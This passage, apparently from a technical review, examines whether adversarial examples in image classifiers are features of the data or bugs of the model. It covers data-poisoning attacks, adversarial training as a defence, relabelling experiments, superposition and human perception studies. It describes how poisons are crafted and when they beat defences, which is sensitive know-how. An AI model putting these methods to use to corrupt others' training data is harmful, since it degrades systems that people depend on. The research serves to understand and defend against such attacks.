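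The mechanism can be calculated exactly in their model, which has one robust feature and many brittle ones. In the poisoned data, every brittle feature has a mean of −ηy, and the adversary used in training may shift each feature by 2η. Suppose the classifier gives a brittle feature a weight of −a, where a > 0, as ordinary training on the poisoned data would favour. On average the feature then contributes aη towards the correct label, but the adversary can reduce this by 2aη, to −aη. A weight of +a leaves −3aη. The best weight is therefore zero, so the robust classifier uses only the robust feature. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, its clean accuracy stays at 84% however many brittle features there are, whereas the clean accuracy from ordinary training on the same poisoned data falls with each one added.

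Tao and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any data and any classifier f:

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂).

Here D is the clean distribution and D̂ the poisoned one. R_nat is the average loss, and R_adv is the average of the worst loss that an adversary can cause within the budget. If the poisoner moved a picture x to x′ and the distance is at most ε, then x is one of the points within ε of x′ where adversarial training on x′ tries to keep the loss low. The loss on x is therefore at most the worst loss around x′, and averaging over all pictures gives the inequality. The inequality requires correct labels and a trainer whose budget is at least as large as the poisoner's.

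The bound does not involve features, which limits what the defence's success can prove. Adversarial training also restored accuracy on P5, whose random patterns are unrelated to any class. It removes every misleading cue that fits within the budget, whether or not the cue is a real feature of the data. The non-robust-feature account predicts the recovery, but so would a rival account in which the perturbations are meaningless.

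The bound is loose. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks typically classify about half of the test pictures correctly under attack at a budget of 8/255. If the share is similar on poisoned pictures, the bound guarantees a clean accuracy of only about 50%, well short of the 84% that Tao and colleagues measured. The training budget also doesn't always need to be as large as the poisoner's. Against P1 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, adversarial training worked best with a budget of about 0.25. However, the adversary does have to search for harmful directions. Training on P1 with random noise instead of an attack gave an accuracy of 17.32%, hardly more than ordinary training.

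Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute, because it runs an attack at every training step, and it lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 on ImageNet whose clean accuracy drops from 76.13% to 47.91%. A victim who suspects poisoning would have to accept such a loss without knowing whether the data are poisoned.

A poisoner can also exceed the trainer's budget. Wang and colleagues used perturbations of 32/255, which reduced the robustness of adversarially trained models. Yu and Sakuma used 25/255. When their attack poisoned all of CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised clean accuracy only from 19.4% to 44.9%. If the trainer's budget was the usual 8/255, this result doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound doesn't apply when the poisoner's budget is larger than the trainer's.

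### Pretrained models and newer architectures

All the victim networks in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet started from random parameters. Engineers today more often fine-tune a network, taking one already trained on a large collection of photographs and continuing its training on their own data. Such a network can already recognise shapes and textures, and these compete more strongly with misleading cues from the start.

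Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that pretraining weakens many poisons. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and compared it with one trained from scratch on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the poison known as unlearnable examples, accuracy was 16.42% from scratch and 61.82% after pretraining. With a later variant, designed to work across different training methods and datasets, accuracy was 10.67% from scratch and 82.72% after pretraining, close to the 84.10% that the pretrained network reached on clean images. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the poison gradually became more effective again.

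Pretrained vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a set of patches, resisted the poisons better than the older architectures did. On CIFAR-10, they kept more than 90% accuracy against that same later variant.

Li and colleagues propose a poison that works on pretrained networks. Each class has its own pattern. They optimise the "dog" pattern, for example, until adding it to pictures of anything else makes a pretrained network classify them as "dog". They then add this pattern to pictures of dogs, which keep the label "dog". The poison left the pretrained ResNet-18 with 14.40% accuracy. Like P4, this method strengthens cues for the true class, and it is not an adversarial poison of the kind Nakkiran described.

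The six earlier poisons in their main comparison don't include the one by Fowl and colleagues either, and it is hard to guess how it would have done. A pretrained network can already recognise animal shapes, which favours the correct label. But it has usually learned non-robust features too, and fine-tuning on the poison could attach those to the wrong labels. The relabelling experiments of Sadiku and colleagues hint that this would happen. Their pretrained ResNet-50 scored about 86% on the two-class WaterBirds task after training on relabelled PGD pictures. If the attack pushed every picture towards the other class, then restoring the true labels only swaps the two class names. If the last layer also started from random weights, training on the same pictures under their true labels would have given an accuracy of about 14%.

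## Whether the perturbations carry features of the data or traces of the model

A network trained on the class-targeted poison classifies clean images of frogs as cats, so it must have learned something from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues think it learned features that real frogs have. But every perturbation is computed from the gradients of a trained crafting model, so the new network may have learned about that model instead. A rough copy of an accurate classifier would do well on clean images whether or not the perturbations contained features of real ones.

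Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, distinguish two possibilities in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their replies to comments on this question published in Distill that August. If adversarial examples are bugs, the classifier gives weight to something that doesn't help classify natural pictures, and the attack exploits it. If they are features, the attack changes something that does help. A perturbation can be both a trace of the model and a feature of the data. In the simple networks that Kumano and colleagues analysed, for example, the perturbation depends on the model's weights and is also a weighted sum of training pictures.

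### Wrong labels without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used no perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and discarded the ones it labelled correctly. A new ResNet-18 trained only on the remaining 18,768 images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

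In a second experiment, Wallace trained a small network to 99.1% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then used it to label the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST as digits. It might label a dress "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy, or 94.5% when Wallace first matched the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to those of the digits.

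Wallace's explanation is distillation, a standard technique in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. He regards training on the relabelled adversarial images as a special case, because their wrong labels come from a trained model and so carry information about it. To illustrate this, he trained a small network on 32 random points in a square, each with a random label, and it learned all 32. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate until the network changed its answers, and trained a new network on the moved points with those wrong answers as labels. The new network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Guessing would do that well only about one time in a hundred. Because the original labels were random, there were no useful features to find, so the new network can only have recovered what the first one had memorised.

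Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. The relabelled training sets also work when the new network has a different architecture from the crafting model, so they can't simply transmit its weights. The new network must be learning the features the crafting model uses, and it would do badly on natural pictures if those features were useless there. They read Wallace's first experiment the same way. A half-trained network may have learned that frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds and therefore label a horse in a field a "frog". A new network trained on that picture with that label learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

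The example is plausible, but a green background is a robust feature. Wallace's result therefore shows that a network trained only on wrong labels can do well without using any non-robust features. This is another reason to rely on D_det instead of D_rand. In D_det the robust features point to the wrong class, so a network can learn to recognise clean pictures only from the perturbations.

The Fashion-MNIST result is harder to explain with features, since no dress looks like an 8. A possible explanation is that the new network learned the old one's responses to strokes and edges, which clothes and digits share. Another is that enough labelled points of any kind will determine a classifier. In their reply to Wallace, the researchers rejected the second explanation for deep networks. About d + 1 suitably labelled points can determine a linear classifier with d inputs, but a deep network can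 fit many more points than its training set contains, under any labels. They also cited an earlier failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. But the argument from capacity proves only that the labels needn't determine the network. Training doesn't produce a random one of the networks that fit, and on MNIST the new network was a very close copy of the old one.

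Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 itself. They used their crafting model to label pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and trained new networks on those pictures and labels. The table compares the accuracy of these networks on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with that of networks trained on the relabelled poison.

| New network | Relabelled poison | House numbers labelled by the crafting model |
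|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.98% | 30.19% |
| VGG19 | 74.95% | 31.13% |
| GoogLeNet | 77.72% | 40.71% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.55% | 40.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.33% | 34.18% |

Fowl and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that the poisoned pictures contain useful features of CIFAR-10's classes. The house numbers still gave three to four times the accuracy of guessing, so a network can learn a fair amount about those classes from the labels another network gives to house numbers. We can't simply subtract this accuracy from the 78.98%, because house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, and the crafting model may have assigned them mostly to a few classes. A better control would use CIFAR-10 pictures that the crafting model labels just as consistently but whose perturbations contain no features of the target class, and Nakkiran had already made such a set.

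### Robust features in the relabelled sets

The new network could also have learned from robust features of the data. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy robust features alone could explain. He took a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Each output is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, which an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower by at most ε‖w‖, so its robustness can be calculated exactly. Goh required the features to pass tests of this kind at ε = 0.25.

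Goh then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled sets, using only these ten numbers for each picture as input. After training on D_rand it classified 23.5% of clean test pictures correctly, and after training on D_det only 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing. He concludes that part of the D_rand result comes from robust features, and reports no sign of this in D_det. He calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier.

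Goh gives the two results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The second total matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for D_det, but the first doesn't match their 63.3% for D_rand on CIFAR-10. The 88% may come from Restricted ImageNet, where D_rand gave 87.9%. With the CIFAR-10 figure, the leak looks larger. Guessing accounts for ten points, so robust features explain at least 13.5 of the remaining 53.3, or about a quarter. That share could be too high, because the perturbations in D_rand could be twice as long as the ones Goh's features had to withstand, and some of those features might not count as robust at D_rand's budget of 0.5.

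Engstrom and colleagues accepted the criticism of D_rand and said it was one of their main reasons for making D_det. They explain the leak using two-class versions of both datasets and a single feature f, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker can change it by only 0.1, which isn't enough to reverse it. In D_rand, the target t is random, and the attack changes the feature from the true label y to y + 0.1t. The average of t · f is then 0.1. A network can learn from this faint correlation that a high f means "cat", and the same rule works perfectly on clean pictures. In D_det, the target is always −y, so the feature becomes 0.9y and the average of t · f is −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will get every clean picture wrong.

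The leak therefore doesn't threaten the poisoning argument, which starts from D_det.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran's comment, whose addendum contains the poisoning argument, is mainly about adversarial examples that carry no useful features. He thinks of a PGD step as having two parts, one that adds useful features of the target class and one that exploits quirks of the particular network. For example, a step towards making the network classify a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, since aeroplanes often appear against the sky. He wanted to remove the useful features and keep only the part that exploits the network's quirks.

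To do this he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, which differed from the crafting model f only in their random starting parameters. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where t is the target class, y the true class and fᵢ one of the ten other networks. The first term rewards a perturbation for making the crafting model answer "aeroplane". The second penalises it if the other ten stop answering "dog". A bluer background would push all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", so the attack has to avoid it.

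The table compares this ensemble attack with ordinary PGD. "Transfer" is the share of attacks that make a freshly trained ResNet-18, not used in the attack, predict the target class. The last two columns show what a new network learned from a training set built like D_det.

| Attack | Success on crafting model | Transfer | Accuracy, true test labels | Accuracy, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
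| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ensemble attack almost always fools the crafting model but rarely fools another network. A network trained on the relabelled pictures learns to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels and learns almost nothing about the target classes. The same pictures would therefore be only a weak poison under their true labels.

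This is the control that the house numbers couldn't provide. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, and the crafting model assigns nearly all of them to their new labels. If such consistency were enough to recover the crafting model, the new network would have recovered it here too. The network could have fitted the labels more easily from the shapes, which predict them perfectly in this training set. The version by Crawford and colleagues with random targets removes that option, because its shapes don't help to predict the label, yet the accuracy of 11.3% was hardly better than guessing. This result also counts against the dimpled manifold account, in which moving pictures just across the crafting model's boundary and relabelling them should be enough to restore that boundary.

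Nakkiran also built a task in which adversarial examples appear although the data seem to contain no fragile features. The pictures are the size of CIFAR-10's and are either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One in ten has the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate white from black even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile when it bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled pictures, which it could distinguish from the others only by their noise.

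He also calls the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature f, we can define a function that equals f on natural pictures and takes the opposite value at points very close to them. This function predicts the label as well as f does, but a small perturbation reverses its value, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Every dataset therefore contains non-robust features under this definition, and we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has them.

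Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features, and agreed that overfitting can produce bugs. Their narrower thesis is that repairing a network's bugs won't make it robust as long as some adversarial examples come from features that help with natural pictures. They noted that Nakkiran's white and black squares cause no trouble without wrong labels or overfitting, which suggests that the data contribute even there. They also didn't claim that the data are the only cause, since some useful non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

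The white and black squares show that bugs can exist, but they don't explain D_det, because a network that fits its decision boundary to noise has learned nothing that would help another network classify clean images.

### Transfer between architectures

In Nakkiran's results, perturbations that transfer better also give a new network higher accuracy on clean images. This holds even within ordinary PGD, where the ℓ2 version transferred 82.5% of the time and gave 33.2% accuracy, against 52.1% and 23.7% for the ℓ∞ version.

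Ilyas and colleagues had predicted that architectures to which the attack transfers better would also learn better from the mislabelled images. If networks pick up the same non-robust features because the features are in the data, an attack that changes them should work on all of those networks. An architecture that uses these features much as the crafting model does should also learn well from a training set in which they predict the labels. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern across their five architectures, and it also held for targeted attacks, a variant Nakkiran had suggested. When Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's ensemble attack to the plot, it showed almost no transfer and almost no learning, and fell close to the same line.

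Five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation has another possible explanation. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 may share its weaknesses and easily learn to imitate its behaviour, whether or not any features of the data are involved. The ensemble attack doesn't have this problem, since every network in Nakkiran's experiment was a ResNet-18 and only the perturbations differed. But the experiment doesn't show why two networks respond to the same perturbation. The perturbation may contain something that real cats have, or the same architecture and training may produce the same weaknesses.

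### The share of bugs in ordinary attacks

Nakkiran had to design a special attack to get bugs, so that work did not show how often ordinary PGD produces them. Crawford and colleagues measured this in 2026. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starts, and averaged their predictions. For each successful attack, they measured the distance between the averaged predictions for the original and perturbed pictures, and divided it by the typical distance between clean pictures of the true class and those of the target class. If a picture of a dog is perturbed to pass as a cat, a score near 1 means that the averaged prediction changes about as much as it would between a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that the averaged prediction hardly changes, and Crawford and colleagues count such a perturbation as a bug.

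The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10. The attacks used 100 steps of targeted PGD under an ℓ∞ budget. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding parameters whose loss stays low even if they change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
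| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on an ordinary network are bugs when the budget is very small, but almost none are at 8/255, the budget used in most of the poisoning experiments. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often require smaller changes to the image than features do, but that gradient attacks tend to exploit features once the budget is large enough. Whether adversarial examples are bugs or features therefore depends on both the budget and the attack.

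They also estimated how large a perturbation has to be before it changes features that the other networks use. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length required was 0.38 for ordinary networks and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a budget of 0.5, between the two. This may explain why a new network learned a lot from their relabelled sets when the crafting model was ordinary and little when it was adversarially trained.

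Bugs were also unstable. Crawford and colleagues perturbed pictures by up to 16/255, then applied the mild random changes used in training, such as flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. The attacked network still assigned the target class to 95.1% of the pictures from ordinary PGD, but to only 3.9% of those from the ensemble attack. For 85.7% of the ensemble pictures, it returned to the true class. Fowl and colleagues applied random augmentation while making their perturbations, which may have helped to keep bugs out of their poison.

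The loss around a bug also has a sharper minimum than the loss around a natural picture, which would explain why sharpness-aware minimisation removes many of the bugs. The method didn't make the features themselves more robust, as the average length of the perturbation needed to change them stayed at 0.38.

Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. Their score also compares only networks with the same architecture, training set and training method, so it would wrongly count a weakness they all share as a feature of the data.

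### Learning without labels

A stricter test is to ask whether the features also help networks that learn in a different way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature is truly useful only if it helps several kinds of learning. They compare ordinary training on labels with three methods that need no labels:

- in contrastive learning, the network learns to give two altered versions of the same picture similar internal descriptions;
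- in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture;
- in diffusion, it learns to remove random noise from a picture.

After each kind of training, Li and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation of each picture. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original pictures.

Li and colleagues built their non-robust pictures the same way as the robustified set, starting from unrelated photographs, but used an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, so the pictures differ from those in D_rand and D_det. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust pictures scored 0.645 with ordinary training on labels but 0.141 with diffusion.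 Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of learning, and they compare them to the meaningless patterns that an attacker plants as a backdoor.

A simpler reason to expect low scores is that a non-robust picture labelled "cat" may plainly show a truck, with only a faint signal for "cat". Learning about trucks helps a network fill in missing patches, while learning the faint signal helps little when there are no labels to predict. The low scores therefore show that networks have trouble finding non-robust features without labels, not that the features are missing from natural photographs. The comparison with a backdoor is also limited, because nobody plants these features in the clean test pictures, yet networks trained on D_det still do far better than chance on them.

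Li and colleagues' transfer experiment is harder to answer this way, because every network in it had learned from natural pictures. They attacked networks trained in all four ways, each with its own linear classifier, under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. Networks can evidently be accurate without many of the non-robust features that label-trained networks share. This fits a middle position, in which the features are properties of the photographs but a network's training determines which of them it uses.

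It also suggests that an adversarial poison made with a label-trained crafting model might do less harm to a victim model that learns first from unlabelled clean pictures and then from the poisoned ones. None of these experiments tested this.

Li and colleagues also question the robustified set. They trained networks on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.52% after ordinary training on labels and 0.23% after contrastive learning. They infer that the weakness comes from the networks as well as the data. Crawford and colleagues saw a similar drop but attribute it to non-robust features that remain within the robust ones.

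### Interference between features

Recent work on the inside of neural networks offers an account that fits neither view neatly. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A layer with 500 units has only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly and few features are active at once. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which one feature becoming active makes the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

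*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that attacks exploit this interference. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05, and the attacker can raise any feature by at most 0.05. Raising the cat feature adds 0.05 to the network's evidence for a cat. Raising the 200 others adds 0.0025 each, or 0.5 in total, which is ten times as much. On natural pictures such contributions are few and small, and the network can learn to ignore them by setting a threshold. An attacker makes many of them add up in the same direction, and can do so again at every layer.

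They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network uses more superposition when each feature is active less often. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except where features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in its robust counterpart. These networks only reconstruct their input, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to image classifiers.

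No one can directly measure superposition in a real classifier, because that would require a complete list of its features. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, and found that the reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. They couldn't change superposition in these networks, so they couldn't test whether it causes adversarial vulnerability.

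To explain the relabelling experiments, they suggest that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". A perturbation towards "cat" might then consist of faint traces of many features that have little to do with cats but overlap with the cat direction in the crafting model. This could explain why perturbations look like noise, but it is less clear how a new network would learn about real cats from them. If the overlaps were accidents of one network, the perturbations would be bugs in Nakkiran's sense, which neither transfer to other networks nor help a network trained on them to classify clean images. Since PGD perturbations do transfer and can be learned from, many of the overlaps would have to recur from one network to the next, perhaps because networks tend to use related directions for features that occur together.

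In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and robustness, but not this explanation of relabelled training. They explicitly leave open the more basic question of whether networks only suppress interference or also use it constructively. If networks use it, some overlaps between features would help to classify natural pictures, and an attack on those overlaps would change useful features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

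## In what sense humans cannot perceive these features

In the abstract of their 2019 work, Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". But brittleness doesn't imply incomprehensibility, and many discussions add that the features are invisible as well. That makes three separate claims:

- The change to the picture is too small for a person to notice.
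- A small change can reverse the feature, as the formal definition of a non-robust feature requires.
- The pattern means nothing to a person, even at a strength that makes it easy to see.

A faint blue tint that pushes a dog picture towards "aeroplane" fits only some of these senses. A person may overlook the tint, and a small change can reverse it, but if it were stronger, anyone would understand why it suggests the sky. The best-known adversarial example, a panda that a network labels "gibbon", is different. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that its perturbation is too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file, and that people see no meaningful structure in it even when it is magnified.

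The relabelling experiments support the claim about reversal. Networks trained on D_det learned to recognise ordinary photographs from changes that fit within a small ℓ2 budget. The experiments don't test whether people can see those changes. Ilyas and colleagues describe the perturbed pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but the networks would have learned just as much from visible changes. The experiments also can't show that the patterns are meaningless to people, because only networks learned from them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, nevertheless glosses "non-robust" as "incomprehensible to humans", although the formal definition doesn't mention people.

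### Objections to the formal definition

As Nakkiran objected, every robust feature has a non-robust twin, and simple arithmetic gives a near-perfect example. Let f be a robust feature that recognises dogs by their muzzles, and let S be the sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Let f′ equal −f when S is divisible by 1,000, and f otherwise. Only about one natural picture in a thousand has such a sum, so f′ predicts the label almost as well as f does. But an attacker can make S a multiple of 1,000 in almost any picture by changing at most 500 values by one step each, which keeps the ℓ2 length of the change below 0.09. So f′ meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although divisibility by 1,000 has nothing to do with dogs.

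Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for less artificial cases among weighted sums of pixel values. If a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over natural pictures, the scaled feature is f(x) = a·x/s. Its usefulness under the worst perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of ε is

E[y · f(x)] − ε‖a‖/s.

A feature is therefore fragile if its weights are large but the sum varies little from one natural picture to the next. Goh tested the main patterns of variation in the pictures as features for telling CIFAR-10's frogs from its trucks. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly useful and fragile. He could produce such features only by combining patterns.

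A feature can be useful but non-robust in two ways. It can add up many fragile patterns, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. It can also mix a useful, robust pattern with a useless, fragile one. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and a usefulness of 0.9, while x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to x₁ or the label. The sum x₁ + 100x₂, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, has a usefulness of 0.64, and a perturbation of size 0.02 can reduce this to −0.78. The same attack would only reduce the usefulness of x₁ alone to 0.88. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, but its usefulness comes entirely from x₁ and its fragility almost entirely from x₂.

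The D_det result rules out such mixtures as an explanation, as Ilyas and colleagues replied. The attack would reverse only x₂, so the new network would learn to connect x₁ with the wrong class.

The same reasoning works against f′. If an attack on f′ had produced D_det, every training picture would have a sum divisible by 1,000 and a muzzle under the wrong label. The new network could fit these labels by reversing f, and nothing in the training set would discourage it from also reversing f when the sum is not a multiple of 1,000. This argument assumes that networks learn the simpler rule, which advocates of the dimpled manifold model might dispute. Nakkiran's ensemble attack supports the assumption, because networks trained on its pictures did learn the reversed shapes.

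So the objections hold against the definition but not against the experiments. The experiments support the narrower claim that PGD against an ordinary network produces small patterns from which other networks can learn to classify natural pictures. This claim refers to how networks train, whereas the definition was supposed to describe the data alone. Goh considers it an open problem to find a concise definition that excludes the mixtures. The score that Crawford and colleagues later used to separate bugs from features doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on a particular set of trained networks.

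### A human choice of distance

Ilyas and colleagues see adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small. They make this precise using a model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, this classifier weights each one by its mean in μ divided by its variance.

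Let the class means be ±(1, 0.1) and the standard deviations 1 and 0.02. The weights are then 1/1² = 1 and 0.1/0.02² = 250, and the classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + 250x₂. A typical input from class +1, the point (1, 0.1), has a score of 26. If an attacker lowers x₂ by 0.2, the input becomes (1, −0.1) and its score falls to −24.

The attacker moved the input by 0.2, only a tenth of the Euclidean distance between the class means. But natural inputs hardly vary in x₂, so 0.2 is ten standard deviations, the whole distance between the two classes in that coordinate. The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance). By this measure, the altered input is 10 away from the mean of its old class and only 2 from the mean of the other. If it had occurred naturally, it would almost certainly have belonged to class −1. We can call the classifier's answer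 a mistake only if we assume that a shift of 0.2 never changes the class, and that assumption comes from our choice to measure the shift by Euclidean distance.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, this kind of vulnerability is smallest when the inputs vary equally in all directions, so that the two measures of distance agree. They also prove that adversarial training with a small enough ℓ2 budget leaves the learned means unchanged but replaces Σ with

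½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ tends to grow with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example, the learned variance of x₂ rises from 0.0004 to about 0.107, while that of x₁ rises only from 1 to 1.19. The classifier then uses roughly x₁ + 1.1x₂. A shift of 0.2 in x₂ no longer reverses a typical answer, but accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from almost 100% to about 87%.

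Adversarial training also changes the direction of the most efficient attack. Against the original classifier, this direction is at 84° to the line between the class means, so the perturbation looks almost nothing like the difference between the classes. After adversarial training, the angle is about 42°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result. The result could explain why the gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers look more meaningful to people than those of standard classifiers.

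In the model, a small change can reverse an accurate feature. This doesn't show that people couldn't perceive or understand x₂, which is just a number. The choice of distance also isn't the only cause of vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

### Experiments with people

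Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed to fool networks also affect people. Their 38 participants saw photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack targeted ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of the visual field. The perturbation had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, large enough for people to notice. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast noise, and the participant pressed a button to choose one of the two classes.

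As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. Many participants worked on more than one pair of classes, so each case here is one person's results on one pair. Accuracy was lower on perturbed pictures than on clean ones in 69 of 91 cases, and lower than on control pictures in 61.

In some trials, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", this time with a perturbation size of 40/255, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs, they chose the target class significantly more than half the time. A loss of picture quality wouldn't explain this, because it would favour neither answer. But people with unlimited time generally still recognised the true class.

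The effect on errors is small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used the same design and numbers of participants, and estimate that the perturbations caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the upside-down control. Without a time limit, another 50 people misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs and 8.9% of the control pictures, so part of the effect may come from perturbations that hide important details.

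Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. At 2/255, they chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the size of the perturbation. A preference for the more distorted picture can't explain this bias, because both questions used the same pairs. Yet when participants classified single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

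These results count against the strongest form of the claim that the patterns mean nothing to people. The participants had not learned to see from the attacked networks, so accidents in those networks' parameters should not have biased their answers towards the target class. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images. The bias doesn't seem to depend on one network design, since people followed the perturbations on 51.5% and 52.5% of trials in a version of the experiment that compared two very different architectures. This gives some independent support to Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which perturbations contain features of the data, but the bias is too small to show how much of a perturbation consists of these shared regularities.

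People do better with patterns they can plainly see. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, most of which asked people to guess the label that a network had given to a strange image. The first used 48 abstract patterns, such as a golden blob that the network had labelled "bagel". When participants chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they could choose among all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than expected by chance.

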